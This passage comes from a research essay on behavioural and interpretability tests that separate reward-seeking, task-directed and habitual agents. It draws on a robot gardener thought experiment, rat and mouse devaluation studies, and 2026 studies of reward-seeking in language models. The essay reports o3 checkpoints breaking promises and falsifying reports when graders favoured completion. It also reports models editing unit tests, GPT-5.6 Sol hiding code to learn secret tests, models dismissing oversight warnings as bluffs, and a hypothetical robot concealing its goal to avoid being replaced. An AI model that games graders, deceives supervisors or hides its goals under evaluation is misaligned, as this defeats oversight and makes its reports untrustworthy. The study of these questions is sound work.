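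They tested this in three grid worlds with a mouse. In the first the cheese was usually in a corner, in the second it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agent followed the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal, or about 1% in the dish world. CoinRun needed no more than 2%, so there is no general threshold. In the corner world, every regret-based method worked when only 1% of the levels made this distinction. The strongest method could edit levels and knew the highest possible score in each. It worked at every proportion above zero that they tried, down to 0.001%.

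Regret-based training didn't always work. The opponent usually has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own experience. In keys and chests, these estimates were poor, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

These results support the view that agents learn proxies because training doesn't distinguish them from the goal. But the remedy assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, that the reward still favours the true goal in the distinguishing levels. The gardener can't assume this, because the robot's reward comes from the probe. Suppose we added training levels in which the robot could press a wet sponge against the probe. O would use the sponge and collect more reward than W, which would water the bed. W would have the higher regret, so this method would make the robot more like O.

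### The picture and the maze

These experiments separated one feature of the maze from another, such as a coin from a wall or a colour from a shape. Both features appeared correctly on the screen. The experiments did not separate an agent's observations from the state of the world, so none of them directly tests the division between goals about observations and goals about the world.

The problem is clearest in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game with the cheese in the corner, where the observation contains everything relevant about the maze. The two kinds of goal can be satisfied in different cases only if the world can differ in some relevant way while the observations stay the same, which can't happen in this game. So "reach the cheese" and "see a picture in which the mouse has reached the cheese" are satisfied in exactly the same cases, wherever the cheese is.

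The shrunken pictures in the original gem experiment were an accidental exception. When shrinking made a line invisible, mazes with the line in different places could look identical to the agent. An agent can't respond to a difference it doesn't see, so we can't tell from its behaviour in those mazes which kind of goal it has.

The keys-and-chests agent came closest to making a mistake that would show which kind of goal it had. The game displays collected keys as small pictures in the top-right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues noticed that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures and left the remaining chests unopened. A heuristic for approaching anything that looks like a key would explain this, but so would a goal of collecting real keys, if the agent mistook the pictures for keys it could still pick up.

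## Which behavioural tests could tell the cases apart?

We can tell an agent that wants cheese from one that wants to see cheese only in situations where its sensor readings don't match the world. The maze games almost never provided such situations. Testing the gardening robot requires them too, because more training of the original kind would only produce more ties between W, O and H.

A dissociation test separates things that always went together in training, to see which of them the behaviour follows. But we can't infer a robot's goal even from a perfect record of what it does in every possible situation, unless we assume something about how it gets from goals to actions.

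### What no amount of behaviour can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to work out what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns wants into a policy. Their planner can be any route from wants to actions, including a biased or foolish one. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if

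$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Knowing the whole policy $\pi$ isn't enough to work out the reward function $R$, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. For example, a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever reward function we give it.

Applied to O, this means that all of the following fit everything it would ever do:

- It wants a high reading and plans well.
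- It wants wet soil, but believes that the soil is wet whenever the reading is high, wherever the probe happens to be.
- It wants a low reading and always chooses the worst means to its ends.
- It wants nothing and just has this policy.

Choosing the simplest description doesn't reliably give us the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward function. No pair that generates $\pi$ can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself, and some empty descriptions come very close to this limit. One pairs a reward function of zero with a planner that always produces $\pi$. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, which is Dewey's construction applied one step at a time. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length,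 so we can't use simplicity even to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the descriptions most people would find reasonable are more complex than the empty ones, because they must include the strength of each of a person's biases. This claim is a conjecture with mostly informal support. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

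They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about what somebody else wants. For the robot, two modest assumptions are enough: that it notices what is plainly in view, and that it usually does what serves its goal, if it has one. With these, we can reject both the idea that O wants a low reading and the idea that it mistakes a probe in a cup for a probe in the bed. If either assumption is false, the tests below can mislead us.

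### Four situations the robot never met

Let's add a fourth robot, D, which also works by a heuristic. It sprays whenever the probe's display shows less than 40% and a hose is in reach. In training, it behaves exactly like the others. After training ends, the gardener sets up four situations:

1. *Probe in a cup.* The gardener moves the probe into a cup of water, in full view of the camera. The bed is dry and pale, but the reading is high.
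2. *Dyed soil.* The probe is back in the bed. The gardener has dyed the soil dark, but it is dry and the reading is low.
3. *Watering can.* The bed is dry and pale and the reading is low. In place of the hose there is a full watering can.
4. *Cup on offer.* The bed is dry and pale and the reading is low. The hose is there, but so is a cup of water, and the robot can now reach the probe.

| Situation | W | O | H | D |
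|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in a cup | waters | does nothing | waters | does nothing |
| Dyed soil | waters | waters | does nothing | waters |
| Watering can | waters | waters | does nothing | does nothing |
| Cup on offer | waters | moves the probe | waters | waters |

When the probe is in the cup, O already has its target reading, while W and H respond to the dry bed. On dyed soil, H detects nothing pale, so it doesn't spray. Neither heuristic uses the watering can, because their rules mention only a hose. When the cup is available, O moves the probe into it because this scores 9 and watering scores only 7, as with the wet sponge.

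If W, O and H are the only candidates, the cup and dye tests are enough to tell them apart. W waters the bed in both tests, O only when the soil is dyed, and H only when the probe is in the cup.

Real robots are less tidy, so suppose each one departs from its prediction 10% of the time, independently in each test. (This puts a number on the assumption that a robot usually does what serves its goal.) Suppose also that we start with no idea which robot we have, and that it waters the bed when the probe is in the cup but not when the soil is dyed. The probabilities of this result are:

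- for W, $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$
- for O, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$
- for H, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

We divide each by the total, 0.91, which gives a probability of about 0.89 that the robot is H, 0.10 that it is W and 0.01 that it is O.

This calculation depends on which candidates we include. Suppose we start with all four robots equally likely, and the robot does nothing when the probe is in the cup but waters the dyed soil. We would expect this behaviour from both O and D, so each now has a probability of about 0.47. Someone who hadn't thought of D would be confident that the robot wanted a high reading. If the robot then uses the watering can, O rises to 0.82 and D falls to 0.09. If it also moves the probe when the cup is available, O rises to 0.98.

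Other heuristics can be mistaken for W. A robot with one rule for pale soil and another for low readings would water the bed in both of the first two situations, and only the test with the watering can would distinguish it from W. So we can use the cup and the dye to learn which cue the robot follows, but not whether it is trying to achieve anything. To test that, we have to take away its usual means or offer it a new one. The new means should be one that training never covered, because a robot with enough rules could pass any fixed list of tests.

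### Spoiling what the action brings

Psychologists have tested real rats for the difference Papineau described between pressing a lever to get food and pressing it out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food free. They then taught some rats to dislike the earned food and the others to dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that an injection of lithium chloride created the aversion by making the rats ill.

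Afterwards the rats could press the lever but got no food. Those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

The test leaves out food because a rat that pressed and got something disgusting could learn right then to stop, and even a pure habit would fade. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it already knows, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. The second group shows that illness alone didn't cause the effect. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong.

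This procedure, known as outcome devaluation, can also detect habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for some mice and seven for others, a press earned a drink only after an interval that averaged 30 seconds. Before each test, a mouse could drink its fill of one flavour for 45 minutes. The mice with two days of this training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned in training than after filling up on the other. The mice with seven days pressed about equally whichever flavour they had drunk.

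We can't make W dislike wet soil, but we can change what the hose sprays. Suppose the robot learns, in another part of the garden, that the hose now sprays a liquid that dries soil. We then disconnect the hose, so that the robot learns nothing new during the test, and put the robot in front of a dry, pale bed. W and O leave the trigger alone because they expect spraying to make things worse. H and D squeeze it as usual. In a related test for language models, researchers change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes.

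A second procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as before but breaks its link with the action. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* measures the link by

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

Experimenters lower the contingency between an action and its outcome by giving the outcome more often when the animal does nothing. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, found a way to control the contingency precisely with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. He set one probability of water for each second with a press and another for each second without one, so the contingency didn't depend on how fast a rat pressed.

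If a sprinkler wet the bed just as reliably without the robot's help, $\Delta P$ would fall to zero. But W would then have no reason to stop spraying unless spraying had some disadvantage for it. A negative $\Delta P$ gives a clearer result. Manusky and colleagues delivered a drink every 20 seconds but restarted the clock whenever a mouse pressed the lever. The mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks.

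We could disconnect the hose and set the sprinkler to come on once the trigger has not been squeezed for three steps. If the robot has seen how the sprinkler works, W and O wait for three steps and the bed is wet for the other seven. H and D keep squeezing, so the bed stays dry for all ten.

*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that people can fail to act on what they know about the link between an action and its outcome. So even if the robot could tell us that squeezing the trigger was useless, this wouldn't prove that it was about to stop.

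Both procedures separate planners from heuristics, but neither separates W from O, because wet soil and a high reading always occur together in them. Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats has the same limitation. The rats pressed less for a food they had come to dislike, but this doesn't show whether they had been working for the food or for its taste. To find out, we would need a test like the cup, where the usual sensation occurs without its usual source.

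### Disturbing one variable at a time

William Powers took a more general approach. In his perceptual control theory, acting with a purpose means keeping some variable close to a chosen value despite disturbances. For example, a person in a shower keeps the water warm by adjusting the tap when the pressure changes. The test for the controlled variable, as described in The Psychologist, is to disturb possible variables and observe which actions follow. If the person always cancels out disturbances to one variable, that is probably the one they are controlling.

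Merely watching behaviour is a poor way to identify its goal. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens stretching a pair of knotted rubber bands across a whiteboard. The person on the left had secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot while the person on the right moved the other pen. The left-hand pen left a trail resembling a boxing kangaroo. None of the roughly 100 viewers in the first study worked out the instructions, and many thought the person was drawing or copying something. In an online version, 26 of the 203 people who were new to the demonstration got it right. Telling people where to look hardly helped, with 5 of 40 succeeding when told to watch the knot and 4 of 39 when told to watch the pen.

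Pulling the knot aside by hand would have been more informative than watching for longer, because the person would have moved it back every time but wouldn't have repaired a smudge in the kangaroo.

To apply this to the robot, we can measure how steady it keeps a variable $x$:

$$C(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of } x \text{ while the robot acts}}{\text{variance of } x \text{ if the robot did nothing}}.$$

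A score near 1 means the robot cancels almost every disturbance, and a score near 0 means it cancels almost none. Suppose a fan sometimes dries out the bed, and the gardener keeps moving the probe between the bed and a box of dry sand. W keeps the bed wet and lets the reading swing, so it has a high score for moisture and a low one for the reading. O follows the probe and waters the sand when the probe is there, so it has a low score for moisture and a high one for the reading.

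When the fan dries the bed, the soil turns pale and H sprays until the soil is dark again. H therefore scores high for controlling soil colour, and also for controlling moisture as long as the two change together. Powers would accept this result, since control in his sense only requires comparing the present value with the chosen one, as a thermostat does with temperature. The test can therefore identify which variable a system holds steady, and over what range of disturbances, but we need the watering can to show whether the system predicts anything.

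Perceptual control theory also holds that an organism always controls a perception. "Perception" here covers anything computed from the senses, which would include W's estimate of how wet the soil is, so the claim doesn't show that every goal is about observations. The input objection has the same problem. The demonstration with the rubber bands doesn't support the claim either, because the knot was always where it appeared to be. If the person on the left had watched the knot through a camera with a shifted picture, and had known about the shift, we could have seen whether they lined up the real knot or the picture.

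### Will the robot pay to find out?

The information a robot seeks can also reveal its goal. If it already has a high moisture reading but will still give something up to learn how wet the soil is, it probably cares about more than the reading.

Several formal models penalise an agent for gathering information. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), an agent incurs a penalty each time it measures the state of its environment and otherwise relies on its own estimate. The reward depends on the true state whether or not the agent measures it. In *Act-Then-Measure* (2023), the agent chooses what to do and whether to look at each step, and it sees the next state only if it looks. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) adds that measuring can change what happens later. The agent may also not see its reward,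 which depends on a state it hasn't measured. These models are meant for training agents that measure efficiently, but the choice of whether to measure can also serve as a test.

Suppose the probe is in the cup, and the light is so poor that the soil could be pale or dark. The robot can push a rod into the soil to find out. To give W a reason not to water just in case, suppose spraying uses battery power that it will need later. Watering a bed that is already wet costs W 3 wet steps in the long run, leaving a dry bed alone costs 7, and using the rod costs 1. If $p$ is W's probability that the bed is dry, its expected losses are:

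- $3(1 - p)$ if it waters without checking
- $7p$ if it leaves the bed alone
- $1$ if it checks and then does the right thing.

At $p = 0.5$, these are 1.5, 3.5 and 1, so W checks, as it does whenever $p$ is between 1/7 and 2/3. O already has its high reading, so it gains nothing from the rod. H and D have no rule for using the rod.

In this test, a robot that gives something up to check is probably W, but one that doesn't check may also be W and already sure of the answer. The probe must stay out of the bed. If it were in the bed with a slow display, O would also have a reason to use the rod, because checking the soil would help it predict the next reading. And if the robot had used the rod in training and checking had helped it there, checking could be another learned heuristic.

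### When a test gives the wrong answer

Mistaken beliefs can make one robot behave like another, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. Suppose W fails to notice that the gardener has moved the probe to the cup. W starts with even odds that the bed is wet, then sees pale soil and a high probe reading. Pale soil is 20 times more likely if the bed is dry. A high reading from a probe in the bed is 200 times more likely if the bed is wet. W treats these clues as independent and concludes that the odds are 10 to 1 that the bed is wet. Given the values above for battery use, it does nothing, just as O would. If W had noticed the cup, it would have ignored the reading, put the odds at 20 to 1 that the bed was dry, and watered it.

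Such mistakes also undermine the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a 40% chance that W takes dyed soil for wet soil. The probability that W leaves the dyed bed alone is then $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$, up from 0.1. The same two results now give H a probability of only 0.68, and W 0.32. Repeating the dye test hardly helps, because a W that mistakes dyed soil for wet soil once will do so every time. The probability of H can't rise much above 0.71, however often the robot leaves dyed soil unwatered.

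It's better for the gardener to vary the evidence by making the cup harder or easier to see. If the robot waters the bed more often when the cup is easier to see, it is probably using the reading as a clue about the soil. An O that sees the same high reading each time has no reason to change how often it waters.

A related difficulty in experiments with people and animals is that the outcome may not have lost its value. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that this has often led researchers to mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. In one set of results, the participants who seemed to act from habit also found the supposedly devalued outcome more appealing than the other participants did. In another, smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, which was sensible because they knew they would want one later.

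An animal may also need to find out that its tastes have changed. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. A single bout of illness after the sugar made the rats do less of the second action but had no effect on the first. In another experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again before the test, and they did less of the first action as well. A researcher who looked only at the first action in rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again could have concluded that it was a habit.

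Lack of skill is a simpler problem. W may ignore the watering can because it doesn't know what a watering can does. Shah and colleagues turned an agent's picture upside down and the agent got stuck, which gave no evidence about its goal. We could first teach the robot to fill a birdbath with the can, then take the robot to the dry bed. We would expect W and O to use the can there, but not H or D. This training might also give the robot a heuristic for watering cans, so the birdbath should look as little like the bed as possible.

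An unusual test situation can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever so often in one box that it became a habit. Making the food unpleasant no longer affected their pressing in that box, but it did affect their pressing in a different one. The rats still knew what pressing brought, even though habit had kept that knowledge from affecting their behaviour in the first box. Unexpectedly feeding them a different food just before the test had the same effect as changing the box.

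This may help to explain why habits can be hard to find in the laboratory. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried to create them in people and failed five times. Bouton suggests that the habits may have formed but that something in the procedure switched them off. They may also never have formed. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies have found that actions don't become habitual even after extensive training. Bouton's own work shows that habits depend on more than the amount of practice. Rats that had earned food about 1,054 times when a tone sounded were still acting for the food, although other methods produce a habit after about 360 rewards. The rats formed habits more readily when every tone brought food than when only half the tones did.

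A trained network could likewise contain both a heuristic for familiar gardens and a planner that takes over in strange ones. Adding a cup, a bottle of dye or a watering can makes the garden strange, so such a robot would behave like W in every test in the table, then like H when it returned to the ordinary garden. The best precaution is to change as little as possible, for instance only the number on the display. It also helps not to assume that the robot must be either W or H. *Bad habits–good goals?* places human responses on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control, and a robot's position on it could depend on the kind of situation.

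A planner may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose O suspects that the cup by the bed is a trap. If the gardener catches O moving the probe, she will replace O, and it will lose 100 high readings. Moving the probe gains O only 2 high readings now, so it will water the bed like W if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 2%. H and D can't hide anything this way, because they don't consider what the gardener will do. So if a robot moves the probe, that is strong evidence that it is O, but we learn little from a robot that leaves the probe alone unless we know what it thinks about the gardener.

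Lastly, testing one robot doesn't show how often its training method produces robots that behave differently, however many times we repeat the test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a white line, and a few behaved quite unlike the rest, although the agents differed only in their random seeds. We therefore have to train several robots and test each of them. Even if 20 out of 20 behave like H, the method could still produce something else up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence).

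### What can we learn from the inside?

Some of these problems go away if we can examine how the robot arrives at its actions. Brain research suggests what this might reveal. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that earlier work had linked to habits, the mice with longer training began to behave like the others. They pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they used to earn, and they adjusted when the rules changed to make pressing counterproductive. Their behaviour alone had not shown that they could still do this.

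But it is easy to mislabel what we find. In work that Bouton describes, rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain, and practised one response far more than the other. Switching off a region called the infralimbic cortex reduced only the well-practised response, which seemed to confirm that the region controls habits. Only a behavioural test gave the researchers reason to doubt this. Making the food unpleasant also reduced the well-practised response, so it wasn't a habit. Bouton concludes that the region may matter for any well-practised behaviour.

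With a robot, we can look inside the network for predictions it makes before acting. W and O need such predictions, unlike H and D, so if we find none that affect the choice of action, we can rule out W and O without using dye or watering cans. If we do find some, we can try to separate W from O by editing what the network expects a plan to lead to. Suppose we raise the reading it predicts for a plan but leave the predicted moisture alone. O should become more likely to choose the plan, while W's choice should stay the same. Editing the robot's estimate of how wet the soil is now, much as researchers moved the maze mouse's cheese by editing a single value, won't separate the two, because both use that estimate.

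This would also work on an O that knows it is being watched, if we could find the right predictions and change one without disturbing the other. That may be much harder in a large network than putting a probe in a cup.

Inspection still requires some assumptions. If we find that the network compares plans and carries out the one with the highest score, we still have to assume that the score measures what the robot wants and not what it is trying to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed signs applies here too, but few people would doubt that assumption. It is less clear what the score is based on. A variable that matched moisture in every garden we tried might still represent "dark soil or a high reading", and to find out we would have to go back to the garden with the dye and the cup.

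## What do such tests show about language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes an answer or carries out a task on a computer, and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right outputs.

We can apply the two-way division to language models by treating the grader's verdict as the reading on the probe, and the finished task, or whatever the developer intended, as the wet soil. A model like O would do what its grader rewards, a model like W would do the task as intended, and a model like H would follow habits that earned high scores in training.

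The comparison is loose. O sees the reading at every step, but a language model usually has to answer before it gets any verdict, so it must act on what it believes the grader rewards. The verdict is also an event outside the model, so a goal of pleasing the grader is observation-directed only if we extend the term to cover a reward signal that the model may never see. The soil now stands for two things that can conflict, because a developer may prefer an honest report of failure to a task that the model finished by cheating.

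### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, all three models can behave alike, as the robots did in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) changed what models believe about their graders to tell the three apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by how much the model's behaviour changes when those beliefs change.

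Two copies of the same model were each fine-tuned on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they had also shown models acting on those preferences, the copies might simply have imitated that behavior. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that didn't mention anyone's preferences.

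Let $R$ be how often a copy's code has some feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and let $\neg f$ be the alternative. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

In idealised cases, the results would look like this:

| The model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
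|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% comprehensions | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Has a fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A model that acts only on habits like H's should shift little under either belief, but a heuristic more like D's could still produce a large gap. If a model had learned to write in whatever style it associates with high scores, the documents would change which style that was, without the model having to predict or compare any outcomes.

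The documents need two opposed preferences because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. If a copy learned only that graders like comprehensions, it might conclude that users like them too and write them to please users. In early experiments with only one party's preference, this happened often enough to spoil the measurement. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to write comprehensions.

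To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. One learned to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, the version that learned to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points.

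On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its new preference least well. It still leaned towards the grader less than the original did. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at showing whom the model favours overall.

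### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. This run aimed to improve the model's abilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers looked at three choices of programming style. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so they measured the gap in log-odds. If a feature appears at rate $p$ when the grader prefers it and at rate $q$ when the other party does, the gap is

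$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. It grew whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law, which served as a control because the model had little reason to care about it. The gap changed much less when the researchers set two of these other parties against each other.

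The gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but on a set of standard programming exercises the probability that it had grown at all was between 60% and 81%, depending on the other party.

Programming style matters little in itself, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their main test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

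| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

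A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks or of keeping promises would not behave like the late checkpoint. A model that followed the leadership would not either, because it would break its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty.

One transcript also looks like planning. The late checkpoint works out that if it stops, the unit tests will fail and the grader will mark it as having failed. It then makes the promise and breaks it. H never compares outcomes like this. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, and they warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does.

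We can't treat 40% or 24% as the early checkpoint's normal rate of promise-breaking, because fine-tuning on either set of documents lowered the rate to well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew the model's attention to honesty in general, whichever party they described as valuing it.

In the late checkpoint, documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed the rate of promise-breaking, but the belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated it. This would fit a checkpoint that had already been acting as though its grader rewarded completion. It would also fit a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks, which it overrides only when it has learned that honesty scores better.

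### Could something else explain the gap?

The late checkpoint reasons about the documents more often than the early one, and this might have made its gap larger even if it cared no more about graders. But the gap was still larger in the late checkpoint when Højmark and colleagues compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. It was also larger when they counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents. This second check is weak because the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 sets of tasks.

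All the checkpoints could recall the preferences well when asked directly, and later checkpoints did not find the documents about graders more believable relative to the other documents. The trend remained when the researchers used percentages instead of log-odds.

I'm more concerned that a model trying to please users could look like a reward-seeker. While they work, the models mention the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. A model that wanted to please users but remembered only what graders like might assume that users like the same thing. The check on correct recall doesn't rule this out, because an answer can pass if its reasoning recalls the grader's preference without mentioning the users'.

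The word "grader" may also just be closer to programming than "user" is. Højmark and colleagues suggest a follow-up that sets the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as close to programming, but they have not run it.

Each result also comes from a single round of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates were all between 82% and 86%. This consistency is reassuring, but any two of the runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run.

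When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt, which takes much less work, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, and the late one did not do so consistently more. Models can recognise such a prompt as a test. With the preferences in the user's message, the later model gpt-5.5 leaned towards the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. After the researchers added one line meant to make it think about hidden tests, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points. O had a similar reason to leave the probe alone when it suspected that the cup was a trap.

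Fine-tuning avoids this by removing the conflict from the prompt. In about 80,000 answers, Højmark and colleagues found only one in which the model's reasoning raised the possibility that what it had learned from the documents was fake. A model could still have doubts that it didn't write down, and more capable models may learn to notice that someone has changed their beliefs. A small gap could also mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change what it believes while it works.

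### Cheating by habit

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. A model can do this without thinking about its grader, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). For instance, it might have learned to mark every difficult unit test to be skipped. This would be a contextual heuristic much like H's, except that the context is a difficult test instead of pale soil.

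Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, can be used to check for this. Redwood trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. If they learned only this trick, their choice of programming style should depend no more on what graders like than it did before training.

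In gpt-oss-120b, however, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught this model something more general about satisfying graders. These figures are for the choice between comprehensions and loops on the short Python tasks. The gap mostly rose for the other style choices and sets of tasks too.

In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that this model had absorbed less of the training. Kimi may have learned mainly a trick, but the experiment also suited it less well, because the documents described OpenAI's graders and Kimi is not an OpenAI model.

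According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit. When the researchers steered the model's internal activity against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped produce rewarded behaviour, much as the cheese channels helped steer the maze mouse, but it doesn't show that the model wanted the reward.

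### Is a model that cheats pursuing reward?

Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training with reward need not produce a system that pursues reward. When language models began to cheat on programming tasks, many people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. A model games a specification if it produces high-scoring output in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected answers to the unit tests into its code. It optimises reward if it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it.

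Turner thinks that what people have observed in language models is almost entirely specification gaming. He cites a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's view, but one experiment on one kind of tampering is weak evidence about whether a model pursues reward in other ways.

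A model's statement that it wants a high reward does not settle the matter either. Turner lists several explanations. The model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or it may be repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Models' behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Højmark and colleagues report that the testing organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. They classify this as behaviour aimed at the evaluation rather than the task. But a model whose only goal was to pass the tests would have the same reason to find out what they were.

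Turner proposes a test in which a model chooses between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that reliably chooses the reward. A counterexample would have to choose it more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward, and also interfere with the reward signal itself. But Turner thinks such a model is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

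Most of the style tests don't make the model choose between reward and the task, because the code can work whichever style the model uses. The promise test comes closer. When the late checkpoint believed that its grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time, leaving the task undone to do what it believed would be rewarded. However, a model might also value keeping promises for its own sake, especially after reading thousands of documents about honesty.

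The model also did nothing to interfere with the reward signal, so this result wouldn't meet Turner's conditions. But his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer didn't require interference. A model that always did what its grader rewarded but never touched the scoring could fit the definition without contradicting his prediction. For the two-way division, whether a model chooses reward or the task matters more than whether it tampers, since O would still be pursuing a high reading in a garden where it couldn't reach the probe.

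*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler version of the choice, again with checkpoints from o3's training. The prompt asks for a number, and a hint attaches a reward to odd numbers, even though choosing one conflicts with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3.

The model followed hints labelled "reward", "score" or "grade" but not the same hint labelled "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it doesn't follow just any conspicuous hint. By the end of the run, it would decode a hint written in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to reason in. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said the developers didn't want this, and when it was warned that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it reasoned that the warning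 was a bluff.

This is good evidence that the model responds to the meaning of "reward", not just to the presence of a hint. It is weaker evidence that the model prioritizes reward over doing what the user asked. As in the other tests that put the conflict in the prompt, the model may have treated following the hint as the real task.

### Models that grade themselves

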